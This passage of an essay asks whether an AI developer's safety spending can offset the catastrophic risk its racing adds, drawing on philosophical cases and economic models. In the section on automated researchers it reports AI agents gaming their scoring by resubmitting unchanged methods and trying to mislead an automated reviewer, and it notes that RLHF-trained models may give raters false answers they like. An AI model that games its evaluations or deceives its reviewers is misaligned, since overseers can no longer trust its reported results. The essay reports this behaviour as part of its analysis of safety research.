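In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity reply with the example of a lottery. A hundred people each have a numbered ball in a bag, and the person whose number is drawn will suffer some harm. Just before the draw, someone shakes the bag. This has a 99% chance of changing who suffers, but each person's chance of being harmed is 1% both before and after, so the shaking imposes no risk on anyone.

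They then compare three boaters. Meg uses a motor boat and removes as much toxin as she releases. Peg rows, which adds no toxin but stirs up what is already there. Both may change who gets cancer, but neither makes anyone more likely to get it. Greg uses a motor boat on one river and removes the toxin from another, so he raises the risk for one town and lowers it for the other. Stefánsson thinks people who emit and offset are like Greg. Barry and Cullity think they can be like Meg if they buy enough of the right offsets at the right time, because nobody can tell in advance whom the emissions will harm and whom the offsets will protect.

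Stefánsson and Willners then criticised the lottery example. In *Another Shake of the Bag* (2023), Barry and Cullity reply that Stefánsson and Willners missed the point of the example, which is that one can change who suffers without worsening anyone's prospects. According to Hill, Stefánsson and Willners still maintain that people who offset do not fix the harm they cause.

The two sides seem to have different complaints in mind. Someone whose house floods because of another person's emissions might complain that the emitter harmed him, and an offset that saved a stranger's house would not answer that complaint. If he complains instead that the emitter was reckless with his safety, showing that his risk was no higher than before would be a good answer. As long as no AI catastrophe has happened, the complaint against D is about recklessness, so the lottery supports D more than Stefánsson's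 objection counts against D.

D's offsetting is easiest to defend when the risk is extinction, because everyone alive at the time would face that risk. Extinction would kill everyone, so D would not be shifting harm from one person to another, as happens in Elson's example when a tornado hits Jessica instead of Sumaiya. The objection about different victims is therefore much weaker here.

Smaller catastrophes are different because offsetting can move risk from one group of people to another. Suppose D's racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk of an engineered disease that would kill all 800 million people in one region, and its programme removes 2 points from the risk of an AI-caused war that would kill all 800 million people in another. The expected number of deaths worldwide is unchanged, but everyone in the first region is 2 points more likely to die and everyone in the second is 2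 points less likely, so D is in Greg's position.

D might say that it had no idea where either catastrophe would happen. If everyone were equally likely to be a victim, each person's risk of dying would rise by 0.2 points and fall by 0.2, as in the lottery. But complete ignorance about who is at risk is rare. An epidemic is likely to kill more people where there are few hospitals, and a cyberattack on the power supply especially endangers patients on ventilators. D also can't excuse itself by not looking into who is at risk, because Barry and Cullity judge risks by the evidence one could reasonably require someone to be aware of. A company that builds frontier models could reasonably be expected to study whom they endanger.

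Everyday harms are even less like extinction. If a product released in a hurry gives thousands of patients bad medical advice, many of the people at risk are identifiable users of that product. Lowering the chance of a war would not answer their complaint, even if it saved more lives.

### Raising a risk without doing the killing

Byrne defends offsetting differently in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk That You Will Kill Them*. He imagines a gunslinger with four bullets and an eight-chamber revolver who is determined to play Russian roulette with Ben. Before the gunslinger loads the revolver, Annie swaps it for a six-chamber one, which raises Ben's risk of dying from 50% to 67%. The gunslinger then fires, and Ben dies.

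Byrne thinks Annie did Ben a terrible wrong, even though the gunslinger killed him. Byrne calls her act a mere risk imposition because it made Ben's death more likely without any risk that Annie herself would kill him.

In another version, Annie swaps the revolvers and also steals one of the bullets. There are now three bullets in six chambers, so Ben's risk is 50%, the same as if she had not intervened. Ben still dies, but Byrne thinks Annie has not wronged him. Byrne treats whether she acted permissibly as a separate question, since she might easily have been able to steal more bullets.

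The result is different if Annie fires a bullet into the air and stops someone else from doing the same. If her bullet falls on Ben's head, she has killed him, and it doesn't matter that his overall risk was no higher. Byrne concludes that people can offset merely imposing a risk, but not a risk that they themselves will kill someone.

To explain this, Byrne compares mere risk to money in a bank account. If a philanthropist transfers $1,000 to an animal charity and later hacks into its account and takes $1,000 out, a fur trader cannot complain that the philanthropist made the charity richer. Nobody can point to particular dollars in the account as the philanthropist's, and only the balance matters. Byrne thinks it makes just as little sense to call part of Ben's risk Annie's. But when Annie's own bullet kills Ben, there is a further fact about what she did to him.

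Byrne's view differs from Barry and Cullity's in two ways that matter for D. Barry and Cullity think the boater who runs an extractor acts permissibly, but Byrne thinks a boater who removes as much toxin from a lake as she put in still wrongs anyone her own toxin poisons. Byrne is more lenient about forestalling. He tentatively suggests that someone who pays another shopper not to buy a chicken may have offset buying one herself, which is very similar to paying Ned to stay at home.

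Byrne's distinction, which he applies to guns, weather and meat, divides D's contribution in two. Spurring rivals to hurry resembles swapping the revolvers, because the rivals were already dangerous and D made them more so. Releasing a dangerous model of its own resembles firing into the air. Suppose 1.5 of the 2 percentage points D added come from its rivals' models and 0.5 from its own. A programme that cuts the risk from rivals' models by 2 points brings the total back to 10%, but it doesn't offset the half point from D's own model. If that model causes the catastrophe, D has killed people, and it cannot defend itself by saying that its rivals' models are safer. D could have reduced that half point only by making its own model safer or not releasing it.

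Spurring rivals may not always count as merely imposing a risk. Byrne suspects that it matters whether someone increases an existing risk or creates a new one. If a gunslinger is practising with blanks and Annie secretly replaces one with a live round, Byrne thinks that Annie kills the person he shoots. If D's rivals were already cutting their testing, D could say that it only increased an existing risk. If they had been keeping to a safe pace until D sped up, D's case is more like Annie's. A company that joins a dangerous race therefore has a better defence than one that starts it.

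Byrne admits that his account of creating and increasing risks is tentative. He leaves some hard cases unsettled, including one in which someone persuades a second person to play Russian roulette with a third. That case closely resembles what D does to its rivals.

### The mercenary's vest

Any defence based on people's prospects also has to deal with a case that John and colleagues describe. A repressive government has sent Carolina, a mercenary, to kill civilians. She sees a crowd sheltering beside a wall from her colleagues' bullets and fires several rounds almost straight up, so that they will hit the crowd about 30 seconds later. Then she has second thoughts and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. She cannot predict who will put it on, and from her point of view it lowers each person's risk of death by as much as her bullets raised it.

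Nobody in the crowd has worse prospects than before Carolina fired, but she plainly acted wrongly. John and colleagues think she would still have acted wrongly if the crowd had ten billion people and the bullets reached them by a very complicated route. They conclude that any principled theory that condemns Carolina and allows for the difference between harming one person and helping another must also condemn ordinary carbon offsets.

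Byrne can reply that Carolina's own bullets may kill someone, so she does more than impose a risk, and the vest cannot offset that. An air passenger makes storms more likely, but on Byrne's view she never risks flooding anyone's house herself. He can therefore condemn Carolina and defend the passenger without treating similar cases differently.

The case is harder for Barry and Cullity. Carolina leaves everyone's prospects unchanged and doesn't stop her colleagues from firing, so she passes their test on both the standard and attributional baselines. They might say that she owed the crowd the vest anyway, or that she acts wrongly because she means to kill people. They claim only that offsetting can remove the objection about risk, and accept that there may be other objections. But Hill's gunman doesn't mean to kill anyone, and his conduct is hard to defend too.

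A variant of the case also raises a problem for Byrne. Suppose Carolina never fires, but sells her colleagues more accurate sights and then throws the crowd her vest. Her colleagues do all the killing, and each person's risk is the same as before. Byrne's thesis seems to imply that Carolina wrongs nobody by imposing the risk, but many people would still blame her for equipping murderers and keeping the money.

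This version is closer to what D does, because D profits from conduct that makes other companies more dangerous. D could fairly answer a charge of complicity by pointing out that its rivals are not murderers and that it never meant to help them. But that answer doesn't settle whether D was entitled to endanger people for profit, even if it later reduced the danger.

### Lowering the risk in time

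Even an action that only imposes a risk needs an offset that comes soon enough. In Byrne's case Double Roulette, two gunslingers each plan to play Russian roulette with Ben on the same day. Each has a revolver with eight chambers and four bullets. Annie steals two of the first gunslinger's bullets, he fires, and Ben survives. Later she swaps the second gunslinger's revolver for one with six chambers, and Ben dies.

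At the start of the day, Ben's chance of being shot dead was 75%. Stealing the bullets reduced it to 62.5%, and swapping the revolver would have brought it back to 75%. (Byrne gives the middle figure as 25%, but his own numbers imply 62.5%.) Measured from the start of the day, Annie added no net risk. But once the first gunslinger had fired, she raised Ben's chance of dying from 50% to 67%, and Byrne thinks she clearly wronged him.

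Byrne concludes that an offset works only if the person both raises and lowers the risk before any of it plays out. In Russian roulette, a risk plays out when someone pulls the trigger. He is unsure why this timing matters so much, but he finds a similar pattern in shopping. Someone who puts $10 in a charity shop's honesty box and leaves with a $10 dress has bought the dress. If she instead puts in $10 on Monday, sees nothing she likes, and takes a dress on Friday without paying, she has made a donation and then stolen a dress.

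Annie lowers the risk before raising it, while D raises it first. Byrne doesn't think the order matters. But suppose the 2 points of risk D added came entirely from a hurried release in year one, and the danger from that release was over by the end of the year. In year three, D's programme lowers the risk from newer models by 2 points. The figures balance, but the reduction came too late to protect anyone from the year-one release.

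Barry and Cullity think a complaint of recklessness doesn't depend on whether harm results. If they are right, people can object to what D did in year one even though they survived it, and D's chief executive can't answer them by saying that nothing happened. Byrne doesn't settle whether that answer works, because he leaves open whether a risk that never results in harm wrongs anyone.

If the danger from D's release lasts for years, the delay leaves only part of that danger without an offset. Barry and Cullity make a similar calculation for carbon. On the estimates they use, emissions stay in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years, so if offsets take effect a year late on average, about a thousandth of the expected harm remains. Broome put the harm from a lifetime's emissions at about six months of human life, and a thousandth of that is roughly four hours. Barry and Cullity note that this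 is less than the expected harm from a lifetime of driving an electric car, which most people accept for convenience.

D is unlikely to have a thousand years. Suppose its 2 percentage points of added risk are spread evenly over ten years, and the programme cancels the added risk from the beginning of year three. By then, people have already been exposed to 0.4 points, which is a fifth of the total instead of a thousandth. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, that amounts to 3.2 million expected deaths.

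D could run a larger programme and remove all 2 points from the remaining eight years. The ten-year total would again be 10%, but not everyone would benefit. About 120 million people die in any two years, mostly of ordinary causes, so roughly that many would live with the extra danger and die before the programme protected them. Even if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, then, the people D endangers are not quite the same as the people it protects.

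The boater avoids this problem by running the extractor during his trip. D could avoid it too by holding back its models until the safety programme starts to work, borrowing to fund the programme if necessary. If D can pay for the programme only from the profits of racing, it can offset only the danger that is still to come.

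## Can safety spending undo the risk that racing adds?

So far, we have assumed that Developer D's safety programme lowers the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A real developer can pay researchers and set aside computing power, but it can't be sure that this will lower the risk by as much as its racing raised it. If the reduction is smaller, D's defence fails even if offsetting is morally possible.

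### Can money replace time?

Racing increases the need for safety research, and it may also leave less time to do it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument mainly about countries, but the reasoning applies to companies too. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, a more capable generation of models replaces each one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their work. They learn less from each generation and therefore know less by the time models can cause a catastrophe.

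Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes much safety research less useful. A lot of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. These tests help only if a company can stop when the results are bad, and a company in a race has strong reasons to carry on.

D could answer that it will make up for the lost time with money. With twice as many researchers and computers, it may learn as much in six months as it otherwise would have in a year. This works for some research, since a company can try 10,000 trick questions on a model in an afternoon by renting more computers. But finding out whether a model stays honest through a month of unsupervised work takes a month, and researchers who want to build on the result have to wait for it.

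Gan's model of the takeoff period allows for both kinds of research. It assumes that

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ baseline safety share),

where the safety share is the fraction of a lab's computing power that goes to safety research. Half of the baseline learning comes with time, whatever the lab spends. The other half grows with the square root of spending, so a lab that quadruples its safety share learns only 1.5 times as fast. Time is valuable in this model. A year of learning at the baseline speed cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

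Even so, safety spending can reduce risk a lot without delaying capability research. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers a regulator who makes a lab move computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on. Capability research stays on schedule, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. However, the lab in this calculation can't use the extra safety as a reason to go faster.

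Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a different reply from defenders of rapid development, who argue that better models may speed up safety research. With better models, researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous ones and use the models to do research. If nearly all progress in safety depends on having better models, slowing down also delays safety research and gains little.

Gan's figures can't settle this, because his calibration assumes that safety research stays equally productive as models improve. But if better models make it far more productive, an extra month with those models is also worth more. The reply is a better argument for slowing down late, when the models are most helpful, than for never slowing down. A company that accepts it would have to be able to stop then, with its rivals close behind.

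Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that some protection doesn't come from technical research. Legislatures need time to debate a law, and the United States and China would need time to negotiate an agreement that made war over AI less likely. Better models might help the negotiators draft it, but doubling an AI company's safety budget wouldn't necessarily make the two governments trust each other sooner.

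### What automated researchers can do

The reply about better models became much stronger in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and leaking private information. Chen and Kirchner were working at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

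For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents posted their findings on a shared forum before trying again. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

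The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

For example, if a model's honesty score rose from 40% to 85%, the method closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the test results using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall.

The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

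Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the researchers' proposals closed 20%. That comparison favors the agents, because they made about 150 attempts and kept the best, while each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%. But the agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a researcher.

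In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

If results like these hold up, D could buy a lot of safety research quickly. Anthropic has published the software, so other developers can use it on their own models. But the study covers only bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues gave another version the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They note that their tests only approximate how models behave in real use, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

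They also worry that the method will slow down when the problems get harder. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each trial took five days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 150 days to make 150 attempts. D could pay for 150 agents and run all the trials at once, but then no agent could learn from another's results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%. (They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence.)

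A monitor found that agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight attempts, an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reports, but Chen and colleagues warn that future agents may try harder to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even if the agents are honest, a company could release a dangerous model with great confidence. Much safety research involves judgements that people find hard to check, such as whether a collection of tests shows that the next model is safe. Agents could therefore make the same subtle mistake throughout their work without anyone noticing, and more spending would produce more research with the same mistake.

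The reply about better models also depends on safety research speeding up at least as much as capability research. Chen and colleagues suspect it may not, because a company gets quicker feedback on whether a model has become more capable than on whether it has become safer.

### Safety work that sells products

Some safety research makes AI more useful, so the work a developer offers as an offset can itself add to the race. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one in each pair. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to give answers that the second rates highly.

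Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of this technique in 2017, partly because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want an AI system to do. The technique also turned out to be very valuable commercially. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The company then used the same kind of training for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success led Google and others to rush out their own chatbots.

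Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on supervising systems more capable than people until they have tried simple kinds of supervision and seen where those fail. He also thought the work's commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable to them. Without RLHF, he argued, people might have underestimated AI for longer and then faced more sudden progress.

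Critics reply that ChatGPT brought enormous investment into the industry, so bringing it forward even slightly may have done more harm than the research did good. They also argue that RLHF can hide a problem without solving it. A model trained to please its raters may learn to give false answers they like, and a company whose model seems well behaved may feel comfortable releasing a more capable one.

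Christiano's claim that companies would have developed RLHF anyway is plausible, but it weakens the case for counting such work as an offset. If the harm would have happened anyway, so would most of the benefit. The developer could then be credited or blamed only for making the technique available earlier.

Some of the behaviours in the automated-researcher study raise the same difficulty. Customers dislike models that invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a web page, so companies have good commercial reasons to fix both. D would have a better claim to an offset if it funded research that customers hardly notice, such as ways to tell whether a model is hiding its goals.

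### When companies spend safety gains on speed

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. A cyclist who puts on a helmet may ride a little faster, and an AI company with better safety methods may train a more powerful system. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this behaviour that Robert Trager and colleagues developed. In the model, each company chooses between safer systems and more capable ones, and competition gives it a strong reason to choose capability.

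Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a research breakthrough cuts this to 5%, and each step up in capability doubles the risk. If companies respond by going one step further than they had planned, the risk is back at 10% and the breakthrough has only made AI more powerful. If they go half a step further, the risk is about 7%.

The breakthrough has its full effect on risk if companies are already building the most capable models they can. Cheaper safety may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because they were already at that limit. Companies that had been somewhat cautious can respond to a small improvement by building more capable models, which can offset the benefit. A large enough improvement lowers the risk in either case, because companies eventually reach the limit of what they can build.

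Gan's model gives some idea of how much of the benefit might be lost. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and labs keep to the same pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But racing labs increase the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, the labs' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. If D's rivals responded similarly, D would have to fund enough research to remove between 2.7 and 3 percentage points of risk before their response to achieve a reduction of 2.

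*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when computing power becomes cheaper. This matters for safety grants because a company given computing power for safety research can move its own computers from safety to capability research.

In their model, α measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, β measures how quickly performance does, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a company doubles its computing power for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

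2^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the company starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 8.5%. If θ is 2, it rises to 13.6%, because performance improves faster than the company can make it safe. Jensen and colleagues find that when companies are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is less than α/β.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidies for a single company. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the competition, but a very large one can make it extremely unlikely, because the other companies can no longer compete and the subsidized company can concentrate on safety. It might not do so, however, if it has other reasons to build powerful AI as soon as possible. The results are also less certain than a proof, because the researchers checked them on a computer for a limited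 range of values.

Nobody has measured θ for real AI companies, but the models give fairly similar results on when cheaper safety helps. It lowers the total risk when companies can't use the gain to go faster, either because they are already going as fast as they can or a rule stops them. It can also lower the total risk when safety doesn't get much harder as AI models improve. Competitors are most likely to spend the gain on speed when the gain is small, they had been holding back, and arriving early brings a large prize.

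### What each kind of spending can reach

D has the most control over safeguards on its own models, but these can't remove the risk that D adds through its rivals. The companies that most need better safeguards may not be the ones paying for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

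Methods that every developer can use could reach those companies too. RLHF spread quickly because it made products better. A method that makes a model slower or more expensive to run will probably spread much less, unless customers or regulators insist on it. Rivals that adopt a useful method may then go faster, as in Gan's model.

Outside evaluation can reveal dangers that a company has missed or would rather ignore, but it lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the results. In September 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes internal controls and outside audits. Gan notes that it doesn't cover how fast the companies develop AI, so in his model it doesn't slow the race. The audits might still lead companies to put more effort into safety. In the model, if every lab raised its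 safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though labs would also race faster.

In the same model, binding limits on the race reduce risk much more than safety spending does. The common pace alone lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%, and also raising the safety share to 25% lowers it only slightly further, to 4%.

D can't buy such a limit, but it can pay for lobbying, research on how to enforce the rules, and support for international talks. Suppose a common rule would cut the risk from 12% to 2%. D would have to raise the chance of getting the rule by 20 percentage points to lower the expected risk by 2 points. That is a lot for one company, especially if its rivals lobby against the rule. If the effort fails, the risk stays at 12%.

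### How much do developers spend?

Outsiders have very little information about developers' safety spending. One of the best recent figures is from Anthropic, published in September 2026. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development during one week in July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). AI-led research and development used about 12%.

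Gan's racing labs spend 5% of all their computing power on safety, which is about 9% of their research computing. If everything else in Anthropic's total was capability research, Anthropic spent a smaller share of its research computing on safety that week than Gan's racing labs do. But the figure covers only one week, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is a substantial amount of computing, but monitoring mainly protects against dangers from OpenAI's own systems. The 20% figure also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research computing.

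Estimates of safety staff are rougher. For a Bloomberg column in March 2026, which Mint republished as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Parmy Olson asked the data firm Glass.ai to look for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave no figures. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. That may well be true, but it makes the real number hard to check.

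Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, says companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power. Its breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers has categories for research computing, other computing, staff and other costs, but none for safety. None of these figures separates safeguards on a company's own models from research that also protects people from its rivals' models, the distinction that matters most for whether safety spending can offset the risk from racing.

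### A break-even calculation

Suppose that without D, models capable of causing a catastrophe would arrive in 36 months, and that D's entry brings this forward to 24 months. If researchers are to know as much about safety by then as they otherwise would have, they must learn 1.5 times as fast. If the models arrive in 18 months, researchers must learn twice as fast. How much more they need to spend depends on how learning responds to spending:

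| How researchers learn | Spending needed if models arrive in 24 months | Spending needed if models arrive in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half comes with time, half grows with the square root of spending (Gan's assumption) | 4 times as much | 9 times as much |
| All of it grows with the square root of spending | 2.25 times as much | 4 times as much |
| Half comes with time, half grows in proportion to spending | 2 times as much | 3 times as much |
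| All of it grows in proportion to spending | 1.5 times as much | 2 times as much |

Now suppose that D is one of three equal-sized companies that share everything they learn, and that each uses 6% of its research computing for safety. D alone caused the hurry, so it has to provide the whole increase in safety work while the other two stay at 6%. On Gan's assumption, the average safety share has to rise to 24% if the models arrive in 24 months, which means D has to use 60% of its research computing for safety. If the models arrive in 18 months, D needs 150%, which is more than it has.

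In the last row of the table, D would need to devote much less of its research computing to safety, 15% in the first case and 24% in the second. That is still a big increase from 6%, but a rich company could manage it. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The evidence from the automated researchers gives some support to the lower rows for problems that agents can test in half an hour, but the top row fits better for problems that take days or weeks to test.

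If D has to spend 60% on safety, it also matters where the computing power comes from. Taking it all from capability research would leave D with less than half of what it had for that research, so it might no longer be racing. If D took it from serving customers, it could stay in the race but would lose some of the income that was supposed to pay for the programme.

The calculation slightly overestimates how much safety knowledge D must add to offset the risk from racing, because faster development means each generation of dangerous models is in use for fewer months. But it also leaves out rivals who respond to better safety methods by going faster, and it counts research that other companies might never use. Better models don't make up the shortfall by themselves either, because researchers would have had the same models, and more time to use them, if D had stayed out of the race.

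It also assumes that D starts spending on safety the day it enters the race. Suppose D waits a year, in the case where the models arrive in 24 months. Researchers learn at the normal speed during that year, which leaves them 12 months to learn what would normally take 24. Learning twice as fast takes 9 times the spending on Gan's assumption, rather than the 4 times needed without the delay. D could have broken even by spending 60% of its research computing on safety from the start, but after a year's delay, spending all of it would not be enough.

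## Is joining the race justified if a safer developer takes part?

Developer D's chief executive admits that racing adds risk and claims that later safety spending removes it. Developers that worry about AI usually give a different reason for racing in public, which is that the world would be more dangerous if only less careful companies built powerful AI. If that is true, it matters much less whether D could undo its 2 percentage points of risk, because the risk would have been higher without D.

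### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. It also concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

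In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, explained how such a company might reduce risk. It can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can become known as responsible, which helps it recruit and puts pressure on competitors to become more responsible. And it can tell the world how the most capable models behave, which is useful even if no competitor changes anything. Karnofsky thinks a company can do all of this much better if its own models are among the most powerful or popular.

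Karnofsky compares cheap AI safety measures to the campaign for cage-free eggs. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and many companies quickly agreed because the change was affordable and the protests were embarrassing. He thinks AI will need government regulation before the risk is really low, but that companies could take many cheap safety measures in the meantime.

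However, the egg campaigners put pressure on the industry from outside, without owning egg farms. A frontier developer could answer that someone first has to find out which AI safety measures work and what they cost, which is hard to do without frontier models.

Karnofsky also rejects a common objection to racing, which assumes that every AI company would like to slow down and hurries only because the others do. He told Wiblin that several leading companies don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He said these companies would be delighted if Anthropic left the race, and would find it easier to hire. He agrees that if every company did want to slow down, racing would be like littering, where everyone would be better off if people who think alike all stopped.

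He concedes that AI progress would slow if Anthropic left, and that he would welcome this, all else equal. But he expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

In Gan's model, one lab's departure lowers the risk a great deal when three labs are racing but not at all when five are. Karnofsky's estimate is therefore more plausible for a crowded industry. But he isn't a neutral judge, since he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, as he pointed out in the interview.

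The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is much less comfortable with the argument. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly writing about AI risk, and left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. When he announced the move, he gave a double-digit probability that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He said that Anthropic itself might play an important part in this, and that everyone who works there should face that possibility.

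Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify developing it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thinks the only viable justification is that somebody else might develop it anyway. He adds that people can misuse this justification, for example if they mainly want to be part of the action.

He believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. The AI industry looks worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that this comparison must also account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If hundreds of them were testing models for governments or doing research at universities, the world without Anthropic might be considerably safer than it seems at first.

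### Why this is not an offset

Marvin, the arsonist in the example from John and colleagues, could have given money to fire safety without burning down a house. A careful frontier developer claims that it has to race to do its safety work, because racing gives it capable models to study, income to pay researchers, and influence over rivals and legislators. If so, the race is more like Foerster's case of someone who can reach five people in danger only by stepping on a bystander's foot.

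The developer is therefore offering a lesser-evil justification. If every alternative would be considerably worse, it has no wrong to offset.

Justifying an act and offsetting it also differ in timing. Suppose Priya drives through a red light because her passenger is having a heart attack. She already has her reason when she reaches the light. Quentin drives through a red light for fun, and an hour later he finds an injured cyclist and takes her to hospital. Helping the cyclist is good, but it does not justify driving through the light.

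A developer's justification for racing must likewise rest on reasons it has when it decides to race. Suppose two companies enter in the same year with the same evidence and equally serious plans for safety research. One later spends $5 billion on it, while the other goes bankrupt before it can spend anything. If the evidence justified one company in entering, it justified the other too. The $5 billion is good evidence that the first company was sincere and its plan realistic, but it can't give the founders a reason they didn't have when they entered.

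The justification also covers only as much racing as the safety work requires. A developer that needs a frontier model to study may have to keep up with its rivals, but that doesn't justify overtaking them. Anthropic has at times acted on something like this principle. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

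Amodei's "Race to the Top" is harder to limit in this way. If good practice spreads best from the leading company, a developer can count almost any improvement in capability as a gain in influence, and it never has to decide that it is far enough ahead.

Staying in the race can also become unjustified, even for a developer that was right to join. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race on its own and devote itself to advocacy and published safety research. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial pressure to continue. Karnofsky has said, speaking only for himself, that he would want to stop if a company's AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would dismiss it and carry on.

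### Keeping a worse company out

Suppose a reckless company, R, is also thinking of entering the race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither D nor R enters, 12% if only D does, 14% if only R does, and 15% if both do.

| Chance that R enters if D stays out | Chance that R enters if D enters | Risk if D stays out | Risk if D enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 12% |
| 50% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
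| 90% | 60% | 13.6% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 14% | 15% |

In the first row, D takes R's place and lowers the risk by 2 points. In the last row, R enters whatever D does, so D only makes things worse. D therefore has to show that joining would keep a reckless company out or make it less dangerous, not just that the company would race if D stayed out. On the attributional baseline, D gets no credit for keeping a rival out, but a lesser-evil justification can count this because it compares the outcomes D can bring about.

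Karnofsky's justification relies mostly on making other companies less dangerous. If both D and R race, D's research and example would have to lower the 15% risk to well below 14%. A tiny estimated improvement would not be enough, because nobody can estimate these risks to within a tenth of a percentage point, and a lesser-evil justification requires the alternatives to be considerably worse.

D must also consider staying out of the race and working on safety. Suppose its founders could set up an independent institute that tests R's models and campaigns for regulation, and that this would lower the risk from 14% to 11%. In the first row of the table, entering the race would lower the risk to 12%, which is better than doing nothing but worse than setting up the institute.

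### If I don't do it, someone else will

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses two excuses that people often confuse. A scientist who works on chemical weapons may say that another scientist would do the job if he refused, or that his own contribution is too small to matter.

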